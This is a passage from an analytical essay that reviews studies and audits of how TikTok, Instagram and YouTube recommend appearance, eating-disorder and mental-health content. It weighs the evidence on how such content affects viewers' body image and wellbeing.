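Meta has investigated a similar question on Instagram. Reuters disclosed the internal study, which Meta had marked as not for distribution, in the October 2025 article *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens*. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then classified by hand samples of the posts those teenagers had seen over three months.

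Of the 1,149 teenagers, 223 often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. "Eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. This excess of about 220% is much smaller than the 4,343% on TikTok, but the absolute difference is larger. The 223 teenagers saw 72 extra posts of this kind per thousand, about six times the number of extra pro-eating-disorder videos on TikTok. If every teenager saw the same number of posts, these 223, about a fifth of the teenagers, received over two fifths of all posts of this kind.

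Meta's category is broad. It covers posts that prominently show the chest, buttocks or thighs, posts with explicit judgements about body types, and posts about disordered eating or negative body image. A swimwear photograph could qualify. Instagram's rules allowed posts in this category.

The 223 teenagers also saw more posts that Meta classes as mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering. These made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for the other teenagers. A loop driven only by worry about one's body wouldn't explain this. Perhaps teenagers who often feel bad are drawn to provocative posts in general, or perhaps they are older or follow different people. We can't tell which from Reuters' account.

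Meta's researchers wrote that "it is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings" and noted that teenagers who felt bad about their bodies might have looked for such posts. Meta also sorted teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, so some of the 223 may have had no particular vulnerability and felt bad because their feeds were full of such posts. Griffiths and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping people by diagnosis, although a diagnosis can also follow years of exposure.

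Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers see on Instagram. That may not have reduced these posts by much. In the study, Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers, because the tools were designed to catch posts that break the rules.

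### What students report about their feeds

A smaller study, *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024), tried to connect what people engage with, what they are then shown and how they feel. It surveyed 230 undergraduates, 78% of them women. The students reported how they used TikTok and how many of the last 20 videos recommended to them were about appearance or eating. They also completed questionnaires on eating disorder symptoms and upward appearance comparison.

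Dondzilo and colleagues tested whether the answers fitted a sequence:

1. Students engage with videos about appearance or eating.
2. TikTok recommends more of them.
3. The students make more upward appearance comparisons.
4. They have more eating disorder symptoms.

The answers were consistent with this order. Neither the students' average screen time nor their general tendency to like or comment on videos was related to their symptoms. These results agree with the equal viewing times in the Melbourne study and suggest that the subject of the videos matters more than the time spent watching them.

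However, the students answered everything at about the same time, so the researchers had to assume the order of events. Symptoms might have led students to engage with dieting videos, which could fit the same answers. Students with more symptoms might also notice and remember such videos more readily.

Twenty videos is also a small sample of anyone's feed. If one video in ten is about appearance or eating, about 12% of students will find none in their last 20 just by chance, and about 13% will find four or more. This random error makes any one student's figure unreliable, but it usually makes links look weaker than they are, so it isn't a reason to doubt the finding.

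### Artificial teenagers on TikTok

Campaigners have instead used simulated-account audits, in which researchers run artificial accounts and record what the feed shows them. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate created eight TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13, two each in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia. One account in each pair had an ordinary female name. The other had a username that mentioned losing weight, because earlier research had found that some people with eating disorders choose such names.

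The researchers browsed for 30 minutes on each account. Whenever a video concerned body image, mental health, eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, they watched it for 10 seconds and liked it. They skipped everything else at once. The counts below add up the four accounts of each type:

| Subject of the video | Ordinary usernames | Usernames about losing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98 | 249 |
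| Body image | 87 | 17 |
| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted the last two rows as harmful. It reported that the accounts it called vulnerable, those with usernames about weight, received three times as many harmful videos as the ordinary accounts, 109 compared with 35. But 68 of the 74 extra videos concerned self-harm or suicide. The vulnerable accounts received about as many videos about eating disorders as the ordinary ones, and four fifths fewer about body image. For these two subjects together, they received 52 videos, compared with 116 for the ordinary accounts. The test therefore does not support the idea that such a username attracts more appearance and diet content.

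The increase in self-harm videos is alarming if the username caused it, but four accounts of each type are too few to tell. If an account is shown one or two such videos by chance and likes them, the feed may show it more, so a single account could account for most of the 74. Running several accounts with identical names would have shown how much accounts differ by chance.

The test is better evidence of how quickly a feed adapts. For the accounts with usernames about weight, mental health videos rose from 6% of what TikTok showed in the first ten minutes to 27% in the last ten.

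The group's best-known figure is that TikTok showed the ordinary accounts a video about body image or mental health every 39 seconds, but that interval is short partly because the researchers skipped everything else. If each skip took about 2.5 seconds, the four accounts went through some 2,200 videos in two hours, and the 185 about body image or mental health were roughly one in twelve. At that rate, someone who watched every video for 30 seconds would see one about every six minutes. That is still a lot for a new account, although a real teenager would also give TikTok other signals that could change the feed.

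According to NBC News' *Women who spend time on TikTok feel less satisfied with their bodies*, TikTok told the Associated Press in 2022 that it regularly consults health experts and removes content that violates its policies. It was responding to a report, probably this one, that it boosts posts about eating disorders. The response doesn't address most of what the researchers counted, because a video about a diet or a beauty product can comply with those policies.

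### The YouTube tests

The same group tested YouTube differently. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube’s Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), researchers searched for 20 phrases related to eating disorders and chose 100 harmful videos from the top results. They opened each one on an account registered to a 13-year-old American girl and recorded the first ten recommendations in the "Up Next" panel beside it. Of the 1,000 recommendations:

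- 344 were for harmful eating disorder videos.
- 638, including those 344, were for videos about eating disorders or weight loss.
- 50 involved self-harm or suicide.

The account deleted its viewing history automatically, so each set of recommendations was independent of the videos opened earlier. This excluded the process that worries people most, in which a feed adapts to a user over weeks. The test measures what YouTube recommends beside a harmful video, and it shows that one search and one click could lead a 13-year-old to recommendations for several more. It doesn't show that YouTube recommends more of these videos to vulnerable girls than to other girls, because the researchers had no comparison account and opened no harmless videos.

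YouTube had already widened its ban on eating disorder content in April 2023. It also said that, for American teenagers, it limited repeated recommendations of videos that idealise certain body weights or fitness levels. The researchers tested the ban by reporting 100 of the harmful videos. A week later, YouTube had removed 17, age-restricted one and added a panel of crisis resources to another. It had done nothing about the other 81, and nothing more had changed after two weeks.

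When the group repeated its test in 2026, harmful videos made up about one in nine recommendations, down from about one in three in 2024, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026). Tubefilter's *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do* (2026) reports that at the time of the first test, YouTube was already taking steps to remove such videos or rank them lower.

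A fall of two thirds is too large to be chance if the group again examined about 1,000 recommendations, but its cause is less clear. The 2024 test started from harmful videos that were easy to find. If YouTube has since removed the worst of them, a new test would start from milder videos, and the videos recommended beside them would be milder too. A girl who searched for such content would still be better off, but the improvement would come from YouTube removing videos rather than changing how it recommends them.

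### What counts as harmful?

The percentages in these studies depend heavily on who classified the posts and by what rule:

| Study | Who or what classified the posts | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and colleagues, TikTok | Software that matched hashtags | Appearance, dieting, exercise and pro-eating-disorder hashtags |
| Meta, Instagram | Meta's researchers, by hand | Includes prominent display of certain body parts, which the rules allowed |
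| Dondzilo and colleagues, TikTok | The students themselves | Anything about appearance or eating |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, TikTok | The group's researchers | Any video about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, including recovery and education |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, YouTube | At least two of the group's researchers | Eating disorder videos that they judged to break YouTube's own rules |

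In the TikTok test, a video by someone describing their recovery counted as harmful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate said this was because its researchers often couldn't determine a creator's intent, and because well-meant videos can still cause distress. The mixed messages in recovery posts lend this reasoning some support. But the YouTube test put videos that merely discussed eating disorders in a separate category, so the group's figures for the two platforms aren't comparable.

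Classifying videos by hashtag is more consistent than relying on researchers' judgment, but cruder. Software applies the same rule to every video regardless of which feed it came from, whereas the campaign group's researchers knew which account they were using. However, a video without a relevant hashtag isn't counted, even if it shows only a very lean body. Creators also disguise hashtags to avoid moderation. The 2026 analysis used software that catches close misspellings, but it would have missed entirely new terms.

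### Real feeds and simulated ones

Researchers control everything an artificial account does, so they can give two accounts the same age, location and behaviour, change one detail and see whether the feeds differ. They can also find out what a platform shows a 13-year-old without exposing a child to it. Other audits have used such accounts to test mental health searches and user controls. But like the simulated YouTube users described earlier, these accounts behave unrealistically, because real users don't like every video about mental health and instantly skip everything else.

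Data donation solves that problem because the records come from people using TikTok as they normally would. In *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of 58 articles on TikTok, eating disorders and body image, Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues (2026) single out the 2024 study for using people's own data. Users in the European Union have a legal right to obtain their records. But researchers can't replay a month of someone's TikTok use with different searches or a different ranking, so they can't separate what the system did from what the person wanted.

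In *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing*, a survey of 335 TikTok users, 51.7% said they came across body image content without searching for it. These answers rely on memory, and pausing on such videos could have led TikTok to recommend more of them.

The donors are also a narrow group. The 42 in the 2026 analysis were aged 16 to 38, and 39 were women (the other three didn't state their gender). They had volunteered through a university and eating disorder organisations, and reported their own diagnoses. Kruger and colleagues found the same bias towards young white women across the field. Donated feeds therefore reveal very little about men who want to be more muscular, including whether TikTok sends them more fitness videos than it sends other men.

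Researchers could combine the two methods by having artificial accounts copy a donor's recorded viewing, once as it happened and once without the pauses on dieting videos. Kruger and colleagues suggest collecting data from new TikTok users, to show how a feed changes from the start, and asking them how they feel several times a day. According to NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use*, Griffiths's team at the University of Melbourne has also sought volunteers for a six-month study of appearance videos, body dissatisfaction and eating disorder symptoms. If the team measures these repeatedly, it could check whether the videos increase before or after the symptoms do.

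## What does appearance and fitness content do to the people who see it?

Psychologists explain the effect of appearance content mainly through comparison. Their account has five steps:

1. A viewer sees a lean, muscular or beautiful body.
2. They make an upward appearance comparison and come off worse.
3. They notice a gap between how they look and how they want to look.
4. The gap makes them dissatisfied with their body.
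5. They diet, try to build muscle or start body checking, which means repeatedly inspecting one's own body.

The second step comes from social comparison theory. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people judge themselves against others, especially where no objective standard exists. A runner can measure their speed with a stopwatch, but attractiveness has no such measure, so people compare their looks with other people's.

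The third step depends on what the viewer wants. A man who has not internalised a muscular ideal can compare himself unfavourably with a bodybuilder and not care. According to the tripartite influence model, people adopt such ideals under pressure from family, peers and the media. On TikTok, peers and media overlap because creators are rarely famous and are often about the same age as their viewers, as Blackburn and Hogg point out in *#ForYou?*. Viewers find it harder to dismiss a physique that a classmate might have than a film star's. According to Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *The impact of viewing thinness and fitness transformation images*, before-and-after pictures may add to the pressure by suggesting that the ideal is attainable.

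Objectification theory describes another way this content could harm people. It holds that people, and women in particular, learn to see their own bodies as objects for others to evaluate. This habit, called self-objectification, does not require comparison with anyone. Comparison theory implies that a post praising all bodies should be harmless, but objectification theory gives a reason to worry about it, because the post still directs attention to looks.

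Researchers studied these effects before social media existed. *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* (2002) pooled 25 experiments and found that women felt worse about their bodies after seeing thin people in the mass media than after seeing average-sized or larger models. Newer experiments test whether social media posts and short videos have the same effect.

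### Eight minutes of TikTok

Blackburn and Hogg randomly assigned 273 women aged 18 to 28, nearly all in Australia, to watch one of two video compilations lasting seven to eight minutes. One mostly showed videos promoting disordered eating, with about a minute of fitspiration (posts meant to motivate exercise or healthy eating). The other showed nature, cooking, animals and comedy. Before and after watching, the women rated their bodies on the Body Image States Scale, where higher scores mean a more positive body image.

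Among women who saw the harmful videos, the average fell from 4.10 to 3.66 on the nine-point scale, compared with a fall from 4.39 to 4.22 in the control group. The effect of the harmful videos is the difference between the two falls, which is 0.27 points, or about 0.16 SD. Without the control group, the effect would have appeared to be 0.28 SD. Internalisation rose among women who saw the harmful videos and fell slightly in the control group, a difference of 0.16 SD as well.

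Blackburn and Hogg suggest two reasons why the control group felt worse. Answering the same questions about their bodies twice in a few minutes may make people more critical. The control videos also showed arms, legs and hands for two minutes, and perhaps even those prompted viewers to compare their own bodies with them. If so, the neutral videos did some harm, and the difference between the groups understates the effect of the other videos.

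Of the 838 women who agreed to take part, 555 didn't answer enough questions to be included in the results. Most of them left during questionnaires about their body or their eating, which came before the video, so the videos can't have driven most of them away and the comparison between the groups is probably fair. But if the women who left were those who found such questions upsetting, as Blackburn and Hogg suspect, the experiment provides the least evidence about the people most at risk.

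The choice of clips is a bigger problem. The harmful compilation included about six minutes of videos promoting disordered eating, whereas such videos made up an average of 1.2% of patients' feeds in Griffiths and colleagues' analysis. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a concentrated burst that few people see in their feeds.

### Ordinary fitness videos

Fitspiration is much more common, and its effects are less consistent. *A Double‐Edged Sword Perspective on Young Australians' Use of Social Media*, a review, describes an experiment by Pryde and Prichard in which 120 women aged 17 to 25 watched either fitspiration or art videos on TikTok. Those who watched fitspiration compared their appearance with others' more and were in a worse mood, but they were no more dissatisfied with their bodies. Blackburn and Hogg suggest that videos of people exercising may draw attention to what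 a body can do. The experiment's fitspiration videos also lacked the harmful themes that often accompany such content.

Chance is another possible explanation. With about 60 women in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only a difference of roughly 0.5 SD or more, so it could easily have missed an effect the size Blackburn and Hogg found.

The women who compared themselves more reported more dissatisfaction, which fits the five-step account. However, Pryde and Prichard randomly assigned the videos, not how much the women compared themselves, and women who already dislike their bodies may compare more. *Upward comparison predicts an increase in state body dissatisfaction after fitspiration exposure* (Ladwig, Schönhals and colleagues, 2025) looked at the change in dissatisfaction as well as its level, which makes existing dissatisfaction a less likely explanation for the link. People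 prone to comparing might still differ in other ways.

Videos may also have a stronger effect than photographs. UNSW's *TikTok and body image* (2023) describes an experiment in which 211 women aged 17 to 28 saw ten images or videos of influencers with idealised looks, or neutral material without people. The idealised images and videos both had harmful effects. But a 2025 meta-analysis cited by Kruger and colleagues found that such content harmed young women's body image more in TikTok videos than in Instagram photographs.

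### Do kinder videos help?

Body-positive posts tell people to love their bodies, flaws included. Body-neutral posts tell them that looks don't determine a person's worth and that a body matters for what it can do. Kilby and Mickelson (2025), in *Combating weight-stigmatization in online spaces*, compared both with videos that stigmatise weight. Their 326 American participants were women and gender-diverse people aged 18 to 67, and each watched one of four five-minute compilations. The stigmatising one excluded explicit eating disorder content. In it, thin creators talked about dieting, exercise for weight loss and slimming clothes, which makes it closer to an everyday feed than Blackburn and Hogg's clips. Participants rated their body dissatisfaction from 0 to 100:

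| Videos | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-positive | 53.8 | 45.7 | −8.0 |
| Body-neutral | 58.7 | 51.3 | −7.4 |
| Travel | 54.0 | 49.5 | −4.5 |
| Weight-stigmatising | 58.1 | 61.1 | +3.0 |

The rise in the last row is small enough to be chance. There is clearer evidence that the stigmatising group ended up more dissatisfied than the travel group, by 7.1 points (about 0.25 SD) after adjusting for each person's starting score. The difference in mood was larger, with the stigmatising group finishing almost 0.5 SD below the travel group on a scale of positive feelings. Pryde and Prichard's fitspiration videos also affected mood more clearly than body dissatisfaction.

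Body-positive and body-neutral videos did not reduce dissatisfaction significantly more than travel videos did. Much of their apparent benefit may come from spending five minutes away from stigmatising content. They prompted more positive thoughts about appearance than the travel videos, but people who watched travel videos seldom thought about their appearance, which some might prefer.

Body-positive videos made people think about their looks as often as stigmatising ones did, which partly supports the concern based on objectification theory. But the thoughts were kinder, and none of the experiments in Kruger and colleagues' review found that body-positive or body-neutral videos did harm.

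The travel group's improvement may also help explain the puzzling result in Blackburn and Hogg's control group. Like that group, the travel viewers answered the same questions twice, but they felt better the second time. The travel videos didn't show the creators' bodies, so the glimpses of limbs in Blackburn and Hogg's experiment may have mattered more than the repeated questions. This evidence is only suggestive because the two experiments used different samples and scales.

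Participants may guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Kilby and Mickelson told their participants at the start that the study was about body image and social media. If participants had simply given the answers they thought were expected, the results would probably have shown a clear rise in dissatisfaction after the stigmatising videos and a clear advantage for body-positive videos over travel videos, but they showed neither. Pryde and Prichard's null result on dissatisfaction is reassuring for the same reason, although guessing may still inflate some of the other effects.

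Kilby and Mickelson also asked people to rate, from 0 to 4, how much they wanted to see more of what they had watched. The stigmatising videos scored 0.9, the travel videos 1.8 and the body-positive videos 1.9. The engagement argument predicts that people linger on videos they would rather not see. The experiment supports the claim that people would rather not see the stigmatising videos, but it didn't measure whether they would linger on them, because everyone watched for five minutes.

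Other researchers have compared idealised content with its opposite. In *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023) showed 226 people Instagram images for three minutes. Body dissatisfaction rose among those who saw idealised bodies and fell among those who saw diverse ones. In *The effects of brief diet and anti-diet social media videos* (2023), 421 women aged 18 to 21 watched two short videos, and satisfaction with weight and shape improved more after anti-diet videos than after diet videos. These comparisons produce a bigger difference than a neutral control would, because one group may improve while the other gets worse.

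The wider research on body positivity also varies in quality. *Impact of body-positive social media content on body image perception* reviewed 56 studies and excluded 19 from its meta-analysis because they lacked control groups or suitable data.

### How large is the effect, and does it last?

Across 48 articles with 7,679 participants, upward comparison on social media (with people who seem better off) worsened body image by an average of 0.31 SD, and self-evaluations and emotions overall by 0.24 SD. At 0.31 SD, the average person who has just made such comparisons feels worse about their body than about 62% of the control group. In some of the experiments, the control group compared themselves with people who seemed worse off, so the effect relative to a neutral feed may be somewhat smaller.

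Similar effects appear outside the laboratory, where researchers don't choose the clips. *Fitspiration, Thinspiration, Body Positivity, and Body Neutrality Contents on Image‐Based Social Media* asked women with and without eating disorders how they felt immediately after using social media. They were less happy and more dissatisfied with their bodies after seeing fitspiration or thinspiration (posts that promote thinness), by 0.13 to 0.26 SD. Only thinspiration was associated with greater sadness and lower self-esteem. The posts weren't randomly assigned, so some women may have looked for them because they already felt bad. But a link of this size suggests that the experimental results aren't just a product of artificial clips.

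The same women didn't report eating more restrictively on days when they had seen such posts. This matters because a momentary effect could become dangerous if feeling bad leads to dieting. Experiments on diet-themed videos give more support for this link. Kruger and colleagues report that some found stronger intentions to diet and more restrictive eating afterwards.

Nearly all of these experiments end within minutes of the last clip, so they can't tell a passing dip from the beginning of a decline. A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each day's viewing adds 0.25 SD of dissatisfaction, and that a fraction r of whatever has built up remains a day later. After many days, the level just after viewing settles at:

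total = 0.25 / (1 − r)

If a tenth of the effect remains each day, the total is 0.28 SD, hardly more than after a single session. If half remains, it is 0.5 SD. If nine tenths remain, it would be 2.5 SD, so large that people would surely have grown used to the videos or stopped watching them before then. The single-session experiments give a rough estimate of the effect of one session (0.25 SD) but not of r, the fraction that remains each day, so long-term studies are needed.

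Kruger and colleagues mention a nine-week experiment in which people who began with more disordered eating later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating. This is evidence that illness leads to exposure. People usually fear that exposure leads to illness, and both could happen.

### SkinnyTok

In 2025 a wave of TikTok videos under the hashtag #SkinnyTok showed very thin young women telling viewers how to lose weight fast. European regulators warned that the videos promoted unrealistic bodies and extreme weight loss. TikTok then blocked search results for the hashtag and redirected people to an eating disorder charity, according to Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists*.

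No experiment described here used SkinnyTok videos. The trend falls between Blackburn and Hogg's clips, which openly promoted disordered eating, and Kilby and Mickelson's, which only stigmatised weight. Both sets made women feel worse than neutral videos did, so SkinnyTok probably does too, by perhaps 0.15 to 0.25 SD after a few minutes. Following the advice carries a different and possibly much greater risk, which body image scales don't measure.

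Blocking a hashtag leaves the less obvious material in place. Michigan Public describes the popular "What I eat in a day" format, in which one creator shows a balanced diet and another dangerously little food. The difference may matter less to viewers than one would hope. Kruger and colleagues cite an experiment in which women's shame, guilt, envy and intentions to diet were much the same whether or not these food diaries included calorie counts.

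Ideals other than thinness also hurt women. Blackburn and Hogg cite an experiment in which female students were more dissatisfied after seeing "slim-thick" bodies, with a narrow waist and wide hips, than after seeing thin or athletic ones. They suggest that this ideal may be even harder to attain because it often requires surgery.

### Boys, men and muscle

Most of this research concerns women. Beos, Kemps and Prichard (2026) ran one of the first experiments on men and TikTok, with 282 participants aged 17 to 30. The men watched three minutes of fitness advice, supplement promotion or travel videos (Flinders University, *TikTok's muscle dream is a nightmare for young men*, 2026). The fitness and supplement videos lowered the men's satisfaction with their nutrition and raised their intention to use creatine, a legal muscle-building supplement.

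Fitness advice videos had a stronger effect than supplement videos, even on viewers' desire to take creatine. Ivanka Prichard suggests that workout advice can make men feel they need extra products to keep up. A rule against promoting supplements would not cover fitness advice videos.

These results are less alarming than the press release's title. Many men use creatine without trouble, and planning to buy it isn't harmful in itself. Beos and colleagues also measured body satisfaction, but their summary reports no effect on it. The more worrying result is that among men with a strong drive for muscularity, the type of video made more difference to satisfaction with nutrition and to intentions to use anabolic steroids, which carry serious health risks.

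HealthDay's *Muscle-Building Supplements Linked to Body Image Disorder in Young Adults* reports that people who used more kinds of supplement had more signs of muscle dysmorphia. The disorder may well come first, since a man who is preoccupied with being too small has good reason to buy supplements.

*The Body as Status* (Curry, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,210 videos from #GymTok, TikTok's muscle-focused fitness subculture. Two raters from a group of 16 clinicians and body image researchers scored each video from 1 to 5 for its potential to harm an impressionable young male viewer, and an AI model classified the physiques shown. The mean rating rose from 2.3 for average builds to 3.0 for bodybuilders. Videos with more muscular bodies received more views, likes, comments and shares, as did videos with higher harm ratings.

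This is what the engagement argument would predict, but several details weaken it:

- The ratings are expert opinion, and nobody measured how viewers felt. Agreement between raters was moderate.
- The harm ratings cover 2,099 videos, although only about 1,570 were on topic. Unrelated videos therefore make up part of the comparison, and probably most of them were in the low-harm group.
- Videos about supplements and steroids were among those rated most harmful, yet they had the lowest average engagement of any category.
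- Recommendations themselves produce views, and the analysis doesn't adjust for how many followers a creator has. A bodybuilder with a million followers would get more engagement under any ranking.

High-harm videos still got more engagement than medium-harm ones, and unrelated videos are less likely to distort this comparison. Two of the researchers, Murray and Lerman, disclose that they have given expert testimony on related matters.

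Videos about masculinity received the most engagement, although they made up only 6% of the sample. They presented a muscular body as a sign of discipline and dominance. Curry and colleagues argue that young men compete for status through such displays, so a viewer who compares himself unfavorably may feel inadequate as a man as well as in his looks.

Looksmaxxing extends this idea beyond muscle. The word refers to systematic efforts to improve one's looks, from skincare and haircuts to surgery, and men's online communities often tie it to a ranking of who is attractive. In terms of the five steps, a single looksmaxxing video supplies the comparison, the gap and a programme for closing it. That makes harm plausible, particularly for facial features that effort can't change. But none of the 22 experiments in Kruger and colleagues' review tested looksmaxxing videos, so the case that they cause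 harm rests on theory and on analogy with fitness content. Some boys may also benefit from basic advice on skincare and haircuts.

Curry and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, in which 91% of American boys aged 11 to 17 said they encountered messages online about transforming their bodies. About one in four felt pressure to change how they looked, so most saw such messages without reporting that pressure.

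### Who is affected most?

Men and women who compare themselves with what they see tend to fare worst. Comparison accounted for all the effects that Beos and colleagues found in men, and it predicted dissatisfaction in the experiments on women. The ideals people already hold also seem to matter, but less consistently. A strong drive for muscularity increased some effects on men, whereas in Pryde and Prichard's experiment, women who had internalised a fit ideal responded much like the other women.

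People with eating disorders are a concern, especially since their feeds contain more of this material. Blackburn and Hogg cite research in which people with a diagnosis reported worse symptoms after viewing pro-eating-disorder posts on Tumblr, a blogging platform, for ten minutes. Few experiments include people with eating disorders, partly for ethical reasons. Blackburn and Hogg excluded a woman who disclosed a previous diagnosis.

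Kilby and Mickelson deliberately recruited more people with larger bodies but found only weak signs that body size affected how people responded. Gender identity also made little difference, though body-neutral videos may have helped transgender and non-binary participants somewhat more than other women.

Little of this research involves teenagers. Most of the 38 experiments collected in *Examining the availability/findability of stimuli employed in social media and body image* involved only women, and Kruger and colleagues found that studies of TikTok rely heavily on students. Their review includes one experiment on adolescents, in which fitness influencers' videos lowered body satisfaction compared with control videos.

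## What happens in feeds full of self-help, wellness and mental health advice?

TikTok redirects people who search for pro-anorexia content to mental health resources, according to *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024). But videos about giving up sugar, lists of signs of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and tips for getting through a bad day rarely break any rules, and few people would want to ban them. Their creators promise to make viewers healthier, calmer or better informed, and the videos often do.

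Self-help, wellness and mental health posts are a harder case than openly harmful ones because people may sincerely want to see them. If people linger on videos they would rather not see, a platform could find out by asking them. But someone with depression may rate videos about depression highly in a survey. If a feed full of those videos does harm, better information about what people want won't necessarily prevent it.

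### What people gain

People with mental illnesses use these feeds for support they struggle to find elsewhere. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which users found ways of coping, reassurance that others shared their experiences, information, community and help from professionals. It argues that many of these users can't realistically leave social media, because stigma and scarce treatment make it their best source of support.

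Milton and colleagues also held workshops with 21 adults who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, some of them self-diagnosed. The participants had trouble connecting what they did on an app with what it showed them next and how they felt afterwards. Milton and colleagues call this "entanglement". A person can value some of what a feed shows them and still have little idea how to get more of it.

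In interviews that Loughborough University summarises, some participants with current or past eating disorders deliberately filled their feeds with mental health content. One described supportive posts as "that little boost that everything's ok". Others saved messages or pictures for difficult moments, blocked upsetting content and reported inappropriate advertisements. The young people Parnell and colleagues interviewed found it helpful to see people with eating disorders living full lives. In a survey by Beat, a UK eating disorder charity, 77% of respondents thought online spaces could be positive for people with these illnesses.

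This evidence comes from volunteers' own reports, and people who found social media useless may have left it. But the interview evidence of harm has similar limits, so it would be inconsistent to trust these interviewees' accounts of a spiral but not their accounts of support.

### Searching for help

In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) tested whether a person who types "depression help" into TikTok gets a different feed from a person who types "I feel depressed and lonely". They ran an audit with 30 new simulated accounts over the first week of January 2026 and collected 8,727 recommended videos.

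On the first day, half the accounts made two searches that expressed distress and half made two that asked for help. Each account watched seven videos after each search. It then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day, while an AI model judged from a screenshot whether each one concerned mental health. The accounts never liked or followed anything. They differed only in how long they watched:

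- Ten accounts watched mental health videos for about 32 seconds and skipped everything else after about 7.
- Ten did the reverse.
- Ten watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds.

Mental health videos soon made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched them, compared with 11–13% for accounts that skipped them and 16–20% for accounts that treated all videos alike. Watching mental health videos can therefore put an account in a content bubble within a week.

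Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that likes and follows matter more, but watch time alone was enough here to produce a large difference. Someone can change their feed by watching sad videos without pressing a button. Real people don't sort videos so strictly, so their feeds would probably change less.

Distress searches and help searches led to almost the same number of mental health videos, but the kinds of videos differed. Among accounts that watched mental health videos, the share was 45% after either kind of search. These accounts received more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones after a distress search, and more supportive ones after a help search. Potentially harmful videos made up 27% of everything they saw after a distress search and 18% after a help search.

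Most of the videos in the broad "potentially harmful" category involved self-diagnosis or "toxic positivity", which dismisses real distress by insisting that people stay positive. Videos about suicide and self-harm also appeared, somewhat less often.

Jamie and colleagues conclude that TikTok treats distress and help-seeking as much the same interest. But their test gave the system little information to tell the two apart. After the first day, the accounts in the first group watched supportive and harmful videos for equally long, so only two searches and 14 videos distinguished someone seeking help from someone expressing distress. An account that watched supportive videos and skipped harmful ones would have shown whether the system can learn the difference from behaviour.

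### How far to trust the labels

One person checked the AI model's labels on 100 videos. The model flagged every video that the checker considered relevant to mental health, but the checker considered 37% of the flagged videos irrelevant. The model scored 77% for mental health, 65% for potentially harmful content and 64% for supportive content on a measure that counts both missed videos and false alarms.

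False alarms matter most in feeds with few mental health videos. Across the whole audit, the model flagged about 25% of videos. If 37% of those were wrong, it flagged about 11% of unrelated videos by mistake. Suppose it made this mistake equally often in every feed:

labelled share = true share + 0.11 × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a rough correction:

| What the account did | Labelled as mental health | Estimated true share |
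|---|---|---|
| Watched mental health videos, skipped the rest | 45% | 39% |
| Watched every video briefly | 16–20% | 6–10% |
| Skipped mental health videos, watched the rest | 11–13% | 0–2% |

After correcting for misclassified videos, the difference between the groups is even larger. But most of the mental health videos that seemed to keep appearing for accounts that skipped them may have been misclassified. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on so few checked videos. If the true error rate were half as high, about 7% of the videos shown to those accounts would still have been about mental health. Jamie and colleagues believe that a single search has a lasting effect on a feed even without further engagement, but to establish that, they would also have needed accounts that searched for nothing.

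The harm figures are less reliable. For accounts that watched mental health videos, the paper gives a harm rate across all videos of 27% after distress searches and 18% after help searches. Its appendix gives rates of 42% and 43% for recommended videos alone. Both sets of figures can't be right, because videos from the searches made up only about one in 20 of the total. If the higher figures are correct, the harm rate was about the same after both kinds of search.

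Jamie and colleagues also report that at least 98.5% of daily sessions included a potentially harmful video among the first 40. A model that wrongly flagged one in ten harmless videos would produce that figure even if none of the videos were harmful, since 1 − 0.9⁴⁰ is 98.5%.

### Recovery posts and algorithmic linkage

Eating disorder recovery posts show how helpful and harmful content can become connected. Griffiths and colleagues proposed the term "algorithmic linkage" for a connection between distinct themes that both engage the same user. It could arise like this:

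1. Some people with an eating disorder watch recovery videos and also watch videos that promote thinness.
2. The recommender system learns that the two kinds of video tend to have the same viewers.
3. It offers thinness videos to someone who has watched only recovery videos.
4. If that person lingers, it offers more.

The system can be right about its users on average and still recommend videos that most of them don't want. Suppose 20% of people who watch recovery videos would also watch a video promoting thinness to the end, compared with 2% of everyone else. Recovery viewers would then be ten times as likely to finish such a video, which is a good reason for the system to recommend one, even though four out of five of them would not finish it.

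The evidence for linkage includes the Pinterest test described earlier and the very strong correlation (.91) between the two kinds of video in 42 patients' feeds. One of Parnell and colleagues' interviewees said of her recommendations, "it's either recovery or weight loss now". Several said they felt compelled by a "morbid curiosity" to look at videos they knew would make them feel worse. That would help explain the fourth step, but it also means some people look for both kinds of video themselves. The January audit can't separate these explanations because its accounts never chose between helpful and harmful videos.

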